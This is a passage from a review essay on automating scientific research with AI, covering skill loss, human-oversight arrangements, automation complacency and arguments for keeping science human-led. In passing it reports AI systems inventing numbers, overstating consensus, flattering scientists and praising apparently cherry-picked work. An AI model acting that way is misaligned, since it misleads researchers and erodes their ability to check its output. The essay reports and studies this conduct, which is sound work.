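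*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured this response. A response above 4 would be very large. Most studies of individual workers find that a 1% rise in pay increases hours worked by well under 1%, although people may treat learning differently. A modest loss of shared knowledge is therefore much more plausible than a collapse.

Another objection in the critique is that the model assumes AI produces no general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension. They find that a community can still end up in a low-knowledge trap unless AI-generated data are a perfect substitute for human effort, although some knowledge survives in the trap. The objection is particularly strong for science, because autonomous research systems are meant to produce general knowledge, and OpenAI's proofs show that they can.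 Researchers' careers also depend on sharing what they find, unlike those of the people in the model. The model describes doctors and engineers, who mostly apply knowledge, better than it describes scientists. It could still apply to what scientists learn in passing and seldom publish, such as which recipes fail.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that every generation in the model makes its choices and disappears, whereas in reality older people stay and teach younger ones. Their teaching should slow the loss of knowledge. But experienced researchers eventually retire, and they can pass on what they know only if younger people still work with them. Ide expects automation to weaken that link.

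Some evidence of this mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers used to post their problems and anyone could read the answers. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing there, and Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the site's decline to people asking AI instead. The figure measures the drop in sharing, and people's knowledge may not have fallen by the same amount.

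Acemoglu and colleagues find that deliberately making AI advice less accurate can leave people better off in the long run. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a policy that would start with a temporary moratorium on agents, to let shared knowledge recover, and then permanently cap their accuracy. According to the critique, this remedy is politically infeasible. A cap would also withhold good advice from people who need it now. A much easier policy is to improve how people pool what they learn, which always helps in the model. In research, that would mean publishing failed experiments and process logs.

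### Uses that preserve skill

People used AI in very different ways in these experiments, and some of them learned a good deal. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers who had the chatbot and sorted nearly all of them into six groups:

| How they used the chatbot | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
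| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

People who used the chatbot to understand the work did about as well as those without AI, and those who delegated the work fully saved only a few minutes. The groups are tiny, but larger experiments found similar patterns. In the improved fractions experiment, people who had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of problems on their own, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. In the puzzle experiment, people who spent a larger share of the time working alone before buying a hint improved more, but the number of hints they bought made no difference.

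These comparisons partly reflect who chooses each approach. In the fractions experiment, people who had the AI but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who never had it. Neither group had any help, so the people who ignored the AI were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial, which avoids this problem. Bastani and colleagues found in that trial that high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but that a version designed to tutor them did less harm.

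The safest approach therefore seems to be attempting the problem first and using AI to understand it rather than to get an answer. Wu and colleagues suggest building this into the software, for example by delaying help until the user has tried something or giving only part of the solution. Liu and colleagues doubt that such features will be enough while complete answers are so easy to get. In their experiment, 61% of the people with AI used it mainly to get answers, even though their pay did not depend on being right. A supervisor has more influence than a software setting and can ask students to explain an analysis without AI's help, as a thesis examiner would.

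With a fully autonomous system, researchers don't attempt the problem. They could still question the system about the finished study until they understood it, much like the two programmers who scored 86%. But two people are too few to show that this works, and a whole study is much harder to understand than a few lines of code.

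## Ways of using AI as an assistant, and how well they work

Researchers can also let AI do much of a study while they keep the important decisions, or do the study themselves and have AI look for mistakes. The fifth premise of the argument against full automation is that such augmentation avoids the harms because researchers still review the work. But people use "human in the loop" for both an expert who rewrites every draft and someone who clicks a button at the end, so the premise may hold only for some arrangements.

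### One study, three arrangements

One example is a study of cross-validation, a way of estimating how well a model will predict new data. A researcher hides part of the data, trains the model on the rest, tests it on the hidden part, and repeats this with other parts. The study's aim is to find which way of splitting the data gives the most reliable estimate when data are scarce.

A researcher can supply the question, let AI do the research, and then approve the finished paper. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report a study run on the autonomous research system they had built. The system compared eight methods and recorded zero bias and zero variance for all of them, so the experiment failed to distinguish between them. An automatic check flagged the problem, but the run continued. The paper passed a check for invented numbers because the zeros were real measurements.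 Anyone asked to approve it would have had to realise that the zeros were meaningless.

A person can instead decide at a few key points. In a second run, the system received guidance at several stages to make sure that the methods gave different results, check that a slow method would fit the time budget, and claim nothing that the logs did not support. This run found differences between nine procedures and stated its limitations. The system's own quality check gave the paper 8 out of 10, compared with 4 for the first run's paper. However, the guidance addressed the exact fault that had spoiled the automatic run. If its writers already knew about that fault, a researcher starting afresh could not have given such good advice.

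In the third arrangement, a person does the research and AI checks it. The researcher would choose the methods, write the code, and probably notice the zeros in the first trial run, when the cause is easy to trace. AI would then look for mismatches between the code and the text, or for a method the researcher had overlooked. Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University argues for this arrangement, "AI in the loop", in Newsday. Hosseini objects that asking people to verify the output of autonomous systems gives humans a secondary role in science.

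### Seven levels of human involvement

AutoResearchClaw divides a study into 23 stages, from choosing an angle to checking the citations. In May 2026 its builders compared seven levels of human involvement on the same ten machine-learning topics. They counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

| Mode | Where people step in | Valid papers | Mean score | Accepted, out of ten topics |
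|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Pre-Experiment | Choice of literature, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.3 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.1 | 3 |
| Gate-Only | Choice of literature, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5.0 | 5 |
| CoPilot | All six points in Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment | 8 | 7.3 | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.9 | 3 |
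| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.2 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues report acceptance rates of 87.5% for CoPilot and 25% for Full-Auto, excluding topics on which the system produced no valid paper. Across all ten topics, the rates are 70% and 20%, which is still a large gap.

On one topic, early guidance cut an experiment from 240 combinations of settings to a feasible 60. Late guidance kept the paper's claims in line with its measurements, but it could not make up for missing evidence when an experiment had failed.

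The finding that six interventions beat 23 is less convincing. No live people took part. The builders wrote the "human" input in advance, and every mode received the same text at the stages it covered. Step-by-Step should therefore have had nearly everything that CoPilot had, plus many simple approvals. Liu and colleagues think the approvals added noise. Chance could also explain the result, because each score came from a single run. When the team ran the fully automatic version three times per topic and kept the best paper, the mean score rose from 4.0 to 5.6, above Step-by-Step's score, without any human input. Choosing the best of three scores partly rewards luck, but the increase shows how much the runs varied.

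The scores are also an imperfect measure of quality. When the team switched off the check for invented numbers, accepted papers rose from three to five, but three of the five contained invented numbers. In a separate test on 25 topics, which covered only the experiments and their analysis, CoPilot scored 0.65 out of 1 and Full-Auto 0.60. The guidance probably helped, but perhaps by less than the headline figures suggest.

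### Three decisions in a social science study

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, used real people in a larger experiment. Agents carried out 200 studies using four datasets, ranging from UK Biobank, a widely used health database, to population registers from Qing-dynasty China. In half of the studies, the agents did everything. In the other half, people had to approve the research question, the strategy for establishing cause and effect, and the publication of the paper. These studies also used fixed code, instead of code written by the model, to process the data and calculate the statistics.

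Three experts found critical failures in 72% of the automatic runs and 16% of the supervised ones. The improvement was largest for the Chinese registers, where the failure rate fell from 88% to 16%. Researchers rarely write about these registers, so the model had probably learned little about them in training.

The failure rate makes the supervised studies look better than they were. 65% of them had a credible strategy for establishing cause and effect, compared with 31% of the automatic ones. The other 35% lacked one, but only 16% counted as failures, presumably because a study that a person stopped did not count. Such a study still leaves the researcher without a paper, even when the reviewer was right to stop it.

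The experiment changed the code and the human role together, and a further 80 runs suggest that both changes helped. In this design, people approve the strategy before the results exist, so they cannot pick whichever one gives a convenient answer. This works much like preregistration and has the same weakness when the data already exist.

Zhu and colleagues also model how researchers should divide their attention. For each step of a study, a researcher spends a share λ of the available effort on a decision point at that step and the rest on general oversight. The best share is

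λ = ln(χna/z) / a

where n is the number of drafts the AI produces at that step, a is how effective attention is at the decision point, and z is how effective it is in general oversight. The parameter χ is larger when the drafts are more alike, and in the model it also increases the work of coordinating them. If χna is no larger than z, the step needs no decision point.

If χ is 1, a is 3 and z is 2, the researcher should spend 14% of the effort on the decision point with one draft, 67% with five and 90% with ten. If a falls to 1.5, a step with only one draft can run automatically. The model therefore supports automating some steps, but it also implies that people need to check more carefully as AI produces more. Nobody has measured these parameters, and the model assumes that people who have time to check will do so.

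### A climate assessment by 13 scientists

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a field test with experts who had good reason to read closely. Thirteen climate scientists used an assistant based on Google's Gemini models to assess the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries heat across the Atlantic. Scientists disagree about how much the AMOC has weakened, and no experiment can settle the question quickly. The study team included Google DeepMind staff and the 13 scientists.

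The assistant drafted an outline, which the scientists rewrote. It then drafted the sections, groups of scientists revised them, and four people edited the combined report. The final report was about 8,000 words long and took 104 versions and 46 hours and 33 minutes of logged time. It drew on 79 papers, and the final text cited 67 of them.

The scientists' two most important corrections were to reject the draft's claim of full scientific consensus that the AMOC was weakening, and to lower the confidence that human activity had caused the weakening from medium to low. They also added evidence the draft had missed, including measurements of heat exchange between air and sea, suggesting that the circulation has been more stable than researchers had thought. The assistant had obscured a real disagreement, and a reader who did not know the field would probably have accepted its version.

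About 94% of the draft's sentences had a counterpart in the final report, while 58% of the final report's sentences had no counterpart in the draft. The 94% figure may overstate how much of the draft was right, because a sentence counted as retained if its theme survived, even if the scientists had reversed its conclusion.

The participants estimated that such a report would normally take 100 to 200 hours, which implies that the assistant made the work roughly two to four times as fast. There was no control group, and some of the estimates conflict. Four of the 13 participants thought the speed-up was more than tenfold, which would mean over 465 hours without AI. The logged time also excludes any reading the scientists did elsewhere. If they had spent all of it reading the 79 papers, they would have had 35 minutes for each and none for writing, so much of the review must have depended on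 what they already knew.

None of the scientists fully trusted the assistant, and eight had seen it flatter them or give in to their views. But they were leading experts whose names would be on the report, and a doctoral student working alone with the same assistant might not have questioned the consensus.

### Human involvement at Agents4Science

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI as its first author and asked the human co-authors to state how much of each stage the AI had done. The conference received 253 complete submissions and accepted 48, according to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025). Authors said that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions, but in only 14.9% of accepted papers.

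The organisers suggest that better work involved more human guidance. The percentages correspond to about 59 almost fully automated submissions, of which seven (roughly 12%) were accepted, compared with 21% of the others. With so few papers, the difference could be due to chance. The share of papers for which AI had done most of the work at every stage was nearly the same among submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%). A little human work may have helped, but there is no sign that people had to do most of the work.

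People contributed most to the hypotheses and experimental design, and left more of the analysis and writing to AI. This division of work resembles AutoResearchClaw's Pre-Experiment mode, which did little better than full automation, and it leaves AI in charge of the analysis, where many of the hidden choices occur. Over half of the submissions had at least one reference that an automated search could not find, which means many human co-authors had not checked even the reference list.

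### When people stop checking

Automation complacency, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it, is a serious objection to any arrangement that relies on people approving an AI's work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which radiologists judged mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. In a 2022 experiment, recruiters with a better AI were less careful in reading applications and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. People could likewise supervise research systems less carefully as those systems become more reliable.

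Compulsory checkpoints do not solve this, because people can go through them without seeing them as a reason to check. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, built a system for literature reviews that requires the user to approve its search, choose the papers and validate the report before continuing. After about 15 minutes with it, 22 of 63 users said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. Many of the users were students trying out a tool, and the study recorded what they said rather than what they did.

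Approval can also become a formality when there is too much to approve. FARS wrote its 166 papers in 17 days. At three hours each, one person would need more than 12 weeks of full-time work to examine them. Checking the process logs would add to that time, and Lotz and Wenzel (2026) note in *Research with AI Agents* that the logs of complex agents are usually too long for people to review.

Even when AI is only an assistant, it can generate material faster than a team can evaluate it together. This happened in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach et al., 2026), in which teams had to produce an empirical paper with the help of chatbots and coding agents. Team members also lost track of one another's work because they worked in private sessions. The study was a small pilot under deadline pressure, but many researchers work under deadlines.

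### Pairs and the better of the two

Another objection is that people may make an AI's work worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, measuring differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The pair did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

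Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when only studies from 2022 and 2023 were analyzed, and that pairs did better at creating content than at making decisions. This gave reason to hope that generative AI would make a better partner.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier meta-analysis in October with 420 papers, all on generative AI. On average, people with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but again did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Publication takes time, so few of the experiments can have used the best models of late 2026.

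AI agents also carried out nearly all of this analysis. They searched for studies, screened 15,495 records and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. So it is an example of the first arrangement, and Vaccaro and colleagues say it needs larger independent audits. Its results agree with their earlier, manual analysis, which makes a major error less likely.

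Comparing a human-AI pair with whichever of the two does better alone sets a high standard, because researchers often do not know before a study begins which one that will be. Most of the tasks also had a measurable result, while supervising research includes decisions that are harder to measure, such as stopping a study that should never have begun. Even so, the results suggest that a person who overrules a stronger AI will often be wrong.

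*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a more relevant trial, on research itself. It randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social science results and find errors in the code. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results, teams with ChatGPT as an assistant 91%, and teams that let ChatGPT work mostly on its own 37%. The last figure is probably out of date, since *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that newer agents can reproduce such results. The assisted teams also found fewer major errors than the teams without AI. Augmentation leaves finding errors to people, so this result counts against the premise, although better tools might change the result.

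### Designs meant to keep people checking

The better replies to these objections change what people have to do, for example by dividing the work. In the 2026 meta-analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task than when they worked on the same part. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, because someone with their own part to do cannot just approve the AI's answer. Islam and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied less on AI when the software prompted them to think the problem through.

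Another approach is to reduce what needs checking. Lotz and Wenzel compare this to testing a laboratory instrument against known samples once instead of after every use. People could likewise limit an agent to tools they have already tested, as in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. They would still have to check that the agent had chosen the right tool and data, but this takes much less time than reading all of its code.

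Software can also direct people to the cases that need them. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) describes a literature review in which AI sorted papers by its confidence and people judged the uncertain ones. The team found this useful but had tried it on only one topic. AutoResearchClaw similarly pauses more often at stages where the researcher has often overruled it and less often where the researcher usually approves. This could make complacency worse, because the system would pause less often for a researcher who approves everything without reading. People might also never see a confident mistake, such as the claim of full consensus in the climate draft.

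*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes a dashboard that helps people decide what to read when an autonomous system produces large numbers of papers. It maps the papers by topic, novelty, score and common weaknesses. Pal and Mueller tried it on 103 FARS papers. An automated reviewer had given about three-quarters of them scores between 5 and 6, so the scores alone don't help much in choosing which papers to read. The dashboard helps people find patterns across papers, but someone still has to read the important ones.

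Having AI check human work avoids much of the problem, because the researcher already understands the study when the AI's comments arrive. The researcher can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, whereas an editor might need hours to rule it out. At Agents4Science, AI reviewers noticed that one paper named two different top biomarkers and that another reported different values for the same statistic in its text and in a table. But one of the AI reviewers also called a paper groundbreaking and technically flawless, while a human expert suspected that its results were cherry-picked. AI is therefore more useful for finding specific mistakes than for reassuring researchers that there are none. AI feedback on human reviewers' drafts works in a similar way, and it made many reviews clearer.

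### What a researcher's own review costs

Only the third arrangement fully preserves the researcher's own review, because the researcher makes the choices and knows which alternatives were available. It also gives researchers the practice that maintains their skills. But it gives up most of the speed that automation offers. The AI review adds only minutes, so the study takes about as long as it would without AI, plus the time needed to address the comments.

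A researcher who decides only at key points reviews those decisions, but not the choices the AI makes in between. In the systems that Luo and colleagues tested, for example, an LLM picked the experiment with the best test score, and someone who approved only the design and the finished paper would not have seen this. The researcher therefore also needs to decide which results to select, and to see the ones the system rejected. The climate assessment suggests that experts who work closely with AI might finish in a quarter to a half of the usual time. They would save more time by intervening less, but would also know less about the study.

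When a person only approves the finished work, a paper can be ready within a day. Approving it quickly saves time, but the work then gets little review. To review it thoroughly, the person has to reconstruct the AI's choices from the log and rerun the doubtful ones, which can take longer than making the choices themselves.

AI assistance takes the least human effort where a computer can check the results. A mathematician who has confirmed that a theorem is stated correctly can rely on Lean to check the proof. Lotz and Wenzel likewise expect the largest gains where researchers can define a correct result in advance and test for it automatically. Their own article had no such test. They let agents search the literature and summarise what they found, but they themselves read every work they cited.

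## Whether research should stay human-led if machines do it better

Many objections to full automation concern faults that developers may be able to fix. Future systems might stop choosing experiments by their test scores, propose more varied hypotheses, and show their discarded results to anyone who asks. Human supervision would then take time and could make the work worse, since people who work with a stronger AI already tend to do worse than the AI alone. Anyone who wants research to stay human-led permanently needs a reason that would still apply if these faults were fixed.

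In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue that people should lead research even assuming that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than researchers at the core tasks of science. They leave open whether the AI's goals match human ones.

### The oracle

Heidari and Mohseni begin with an imaginary oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. It can supply a vaccine against a new virus or a proof of an old conjecture. They think people should use it, but nobody would know why the vaccine worked, and nobody could continue the work if the oracle disappeared. *Implications of Automating Science* (Kureha, 2023) discusses a short story by Ted Chiang with a similar premise, in which superior "metahumans" do all the original research and the few remaining human scientists try to make sense of it.

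The argument that follows has four steps:

1. One indispensable aim of science is durable, collective human understanding of the world, in the service of human ends and values.
2. Knowledge alone does not achieve this aim. A person can know that something is true because a reliable source said so, but to understand it they have to grasp the explanation themselves.
3. Heavy reliance on AI can therefore add to knowledge while understanding declines, even if the AI never makes a mistake.
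4. People should delegate research tasks to AI only in ways that preserve human understanding and human control over the direction of research.

Understanding here includes being able to explain and challenge a claim, and keeping the skills to do research without depending on a particular AI system. It is collective because no single person has to grasp everything, as long as the community as a whole does. It is durable if members pass it on to new researchers.

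The first step is the most open to dispute. The philosopher Alexander Bird holds that science progresses by accumulating knowledge, and on that view the oracle would be the greatest scientific advance in history. Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for valuing understanding as well as knowledge. Understanding is valuable in itself, it lets people notice and correct failures, and a society cannot really govern itself if it cannot contest its machines' conclusions.

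The value of understanding for its own sake is unlikely to persuade someone who is waiting for a cure. The need to correct failures is more persuasive, but it depends on people having no independent way to confirm that AI is reliable and has acceptable goals. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this reason would carry less weight if someone provably solved that problem. Self-government is the reason that weakens least as AI improves, but it is a better reason for people to understand and direct research than for them to do every part of it.

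A case from chemistry illustrates why automated research needs independent checks. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) reports that a reanalysis by the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop found that none was new, and that *Nature* later published a correction. Palgrave and Schoop could check the claim because they knew how to interpret the data themselves.

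A better system would make fewer mistakes, but fewer people might be able to find them. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves operators to deal with rare and serious failures while taking away the routine practice that would prepare them.

### The two-part test

Heidari and Mohseni turn their conclusion into a test with two parts:

- **Human understanding.** Researchers may hand a task to AI only if the scientific community stays able to make sense of the results and argue for or against them without relying on the AI, and does not lose the skills this takes.
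- **Human direction.** Accountable people decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. The public and its institutions set the goals and priorities, and researchers make the scientific judgments.

They then apply the test to each phase of research:

| Phase | What AI may do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Suggest questions and hypotheses | The choice, which a named researcher has to justify |
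| Choosing a method | Propose and criticise methods | The decision to use a method they understand |
| Carrying out the study | Tasks that add little to understanding, such as screening papers for a review | Tasks that produce understanding, such as an ethnographer's contact with participants |
| Checking results | Most of the work | Understanding of any correction that changes a result |
| Interpretation | Offer other readings | The final judgment |
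| Writing | Elaborate and polish | The argument |
| Peer review | Check statistics, code and references | Judgment of the central argument |
| Training | Help students who are already competent | Students' practice of core skills |

Nobody can see whether a researcher had an idea before or after asking a chatbot, so the test relies on what others can check. Examiners can ask a doctoral student to analyse data in front of them, and reviewers can ask an author to defend a claim. Someone who can answer for the work without AI passes, however much AI they used. For example, Heidari and Mohseni disclose in their own paper that Claude suggested much of the wording of the two-part test and identified four of the main objections to their principle.

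The test has a gap, however, because it considers only effects on the community as a whole. A single laboratory that automates everything hardly changes what the community can do, so its decision nearly always passes. But if every laboratory makes the same decision, the skills disappear. The test can help a funder or a university decide what to protect, but it gives an individual researcher little reason to limit automation.

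### A drug that works for unknown reasons

Suppose an AI system finds a compound that cuts deaths from heart failure by a fifth in clinical trials, but nobody knows how it works. The research is still under human direction if public institutions made heart failure a priority and a named researcher chose to test this compound for reasons they can state. But it lacks human understanding, even though chemists can make the drug and statisticians can explain the trials.

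Doctors may still prescribe the drug without knowing how it works. They used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full explanation, and they still use lithium that way. Heidari and Mohseni would label the discovery "verified but not yet understood" in the scientific record. Later papers that relied on the drug's effect would have to state that they depended on an unexplained finding. Funders would pay for research into the mechanism, and this drug would get high priority because its failure could kill people.

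The label is useful because it keeps readers from mistaking a well-tested result for an explained one. Without knowing the mechanism, doctors may not foresee which other medicines are dangerous to combine with the drug, or which patients outside the trials it would harm. An AI better than any pharmacologist might predict these dangers too, and the human explanation would then mainly serve to check the AI's predictions.

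The example also suggests that the test is less strict than it sounds. The test allows delegation only where the community can understand the result, but the drug needs no exemption because the framework governs what counts as understood, not what society may use. In practice, it would stop very few discoveries. It would mainly require people to admit what they don't understand, work on the most important gaps and keep training researchers.

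A separate procedure covers emergencies in which even research should skip the work of understanding. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must decide democratically, and researchers must disclose the decision and return to the explanation later. A democratic decision could take longer than the emergency allows, so governments would need to agree in advance on who can make it.

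### Slower cures

The most serious objection is that if AI alone could cure a disease years sooner, insisting on human understanding would let more people die. Heidari and Mohseni reply that patients can have the cure first and scientists can explain it afterwards. They also admit that money spent explaining a drug that already works cannot be spent finding another.

How much human involvement slows research depends on what else slows it. In medicine, the main delay is testing. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, cite an estimate of $2.6 billion to bring a new drug to market, and note that trials can take a decade and need volunteers, who are scarce. If it took two years to find a drug and eight to test it, an AI that found it instantly would shorten the process by a fifth. An AI that chose drugs less likely to fail would save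 more. Tomašev and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, which has no obvious reason to play down what automation can do. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also says the biggest question for policymakers and funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

The objection is therefore weaker in medicine, where people most often raise it, than in fields where a computer can check results in minutes. In those fields, waiting for people to understand each step could cause most of the delay. Heidari and Mohseni's reply justifies taking some time for understanding, but it doesn't establish how much.

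### Trust in experts and trust in machines

One argument for trusting an AI with a good record is that scientists have always relied on things they don't understand themselves, as when a biologist trusts a statistician. Heidari and Mohseni answer that the statistician understands the method and can explain it, whereas nobody may understand the AI's result.

This is a good reply to the oracle, which never explains anything, but real systems do explain their results. If an AI could teach its results better than a human expert, a biologist who asked it enough questions would come to understand them. Heidari and Mohseni allow for this, since they accept that people can gain genuine understanding with AI's help. Understanding would then be limited by the time people have to learn, and the objection would succeed for any result that someone had studied.

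A related objection is that AI systems could join the scientific community, so their understanding would count too. Heidari and Mohseni reply that science serves human ends, and that understanding serves those ends only when people have it. This is partly true by definition, because they define the aim as human understanding. But an AI that understood a disease and explained it on request would also serve human ends. Their better point is that people would still need an independent check on machines whose aims they could not confirm.

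They also note that AI systems cannot currently answer for their claims as members of the community do. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, go further and refuse to call these systems scientists. In their view, a scientist must understand moral duties and be motivated to follow them, and there is not enough evidence that current AI does either. Both papers accept that this could change, so neither gives a permanent reason to keep AI out.

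The remaining objection about trust is that scientists lose skills all the time. Few can calculate by hand what their statistical software calculates, and this has done little harm to science. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, agree that scientists could safely forget how to use a slide rule, but not how to reason critically, communicate clearly or think imaginatively.

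Heidari and Mohseni point to two differences from the past. When most researchers stopped doing a task, specialists and toolmakers usually still understood it. People also had to judge the results of earlier tools, whereas AI can also judge them. Their example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a computer that checked more cases than any person could. Mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program.

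These differences don't show which skills to keep, because a task can look routine and still teach something important. Da Silva and colleagues mention knowing how a pipette feels when something is wrong, which students may never learn if robots do the pipetting. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that a field could decide not to fully automate certain entry-level work, such as experiments on how proteins interact, and they call for studies of how delegation affects training. Until those studies exist, it is reasonable to protect more skills than may prove necessary, because a field can drop a skill much more easily than recover one.

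### An AI that knows what people value

An AI that knew perfectly what people value might represent them better in choosing research questions than scientists and funders, who now make most of these choices with little public input. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI that gathers preferences and proposes research agendas, but they want people to make the decision. They compare this to an election. Even if a machine could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens having debated and voted.

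The comparison works well for large decisions, such as how much to spend on cancer and how much on malaria. People also change their minds as they debate these decisions, so there may be no settled preference for an AI to discover beforehand. The comparison works less well for the thousands of small choices within a study, which nobody votes on now. Heidari and Mohseni leave many of those choices to AI, provided people set the standards and can reject its proposals. This reply depends least on AI having faults, and it would still apply to the oracle, because someone has to ask the oracle questions.

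### The case for building AI scientists

If AI is the better researcher, keeping people in charge harms others, including patients who receive a treatment late and anyone who acts on a false result that a machine would have avoided. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for autonomous systems. They argue that the main limit on science is increasingly how much information people can process and how many hypotheses they can form and test.

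Many fields have far more possible theories than people could examine. Cosmologists can write down families of theories of gravity, and biologists face an enormous number of possible interactions between genes. Researchers use intuition to pick a few promising candidates and leave most of the rest unexplored. A system that can test a million candidate theories will find some that no person would have tried. Several members of the team helped to build Denario, a system of agents for scientific research. In one demonstration, it identified the hidden symmetries that keep certain modified theories of gravity free of "ghosts", unphysical solutions that make a theory unstable. One demonstration by a system's own developers is limited evidence, but the argument does not depend on it.

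Automation also frees experts' time. Hosseini and colleagues describe ORGANA, a laboratory system that can clean electrodes overnight, a job that takes a researcher up to six hours. The developers of another system, otto-SR, say it did twelve work-years of systematic reviewing in two days. Making research easier can also broaden a field. Kellogg Insight's *AI's perfection problem* (2026) reports a study by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, which found that after AlphaFold made protein structures easy to predict, biologists kept their traditional methods and studied a broader range of proteins. Drug development has not yet become faster.

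Jimenez and colleagues oppose releasing such systems into science as it is now. They expect a flood of plausible papers, less variety in methods and a decline in human expertise, and worry that agents could help someone make a weapon. They think good rules make a technology usable on a large scale, as traffic codes did for cars. Under their proposals, papers would include a machine-readable record of what AI did and code that others could rerun. Agents with access to dangerous tools would have to pass safety tests first, and a person would have to authorise any physical experiment that an AI started. Funders would support unusual methods and attempts to refute popular results, and universities would promote people for depth instead of volume.

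This is the best version of the case for automation because it accepts most of the critics' evidence, but it has two weaknesses. First, many of the proposals are still open problems, as Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge, and the systems are arriving before the institutions have changed. Second, Jimenez and colleagues give people the task of imagining new conceptual frameworks because they think AI is better at extending existing ideas. That may be true now, but the reason would no longer hold if AI became better at both. Their view that people have to understand what a discovery means and take responsibility for it would remain, and it is close to Heidari and Mohseni's position.

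### The case for restraint

Julian Togelius, who studies AI in games, objects to the goal of full automation itself. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, he protested during a panel on automating research, then explained why in a blog post, *Please, don't automate science!* He argues that many people love doing research and find meaning in it, and that full automation would take that away. When asked whether the joy of research was worth more than a cure for cancer, he replied that science was already making progress with people in charge.

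*In defence of the human agency*, a response on the forum LessWrong, agrees that people use "curing cancer" to justify things that would otherwise be much harder to justify. It also points out that most people never get to do such enjoyable work, and that AI scientists will probably arrive well before robots that can pick fruit.

Togelius's argument gets stronger as AI improves, because people would then have less reason to pay a human researcher. But researchers' enjoyment is a weak reason for the public to fund slower research, and people could still do science for pleasure, as they still play chess. There is also little good evidence on how AI affects researchers' satisfaction. Hosseini and colleagues cite a survey of 1,018 researchers in which 82% became less satisfied with their work, but those figures match a 2024 paper on a materials laboratory. MIT disowned that paper in 2025, saying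 it had no confidence in the data.

*The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (Trotta, 2026) focuses more on what universities are for. Trotta, a cosmologist, recalls a colleague who could now do in a day what used to take three months. Part of Trotta's case relies on faults that may not last, such as AI agents scoring under 20% at replicating astrophysics papers in 2025. But Trotta also argues, independently of those faults, that academia exists to advance knowledge for humans and to educate them. A university that can buy research cheaply from a machine has less reason to pay for doctoral students, and even less as the machines improve. Trotta calls for restraint and for a debate between scientists and scholars in the humanities, but doesn't say which uses should stop.

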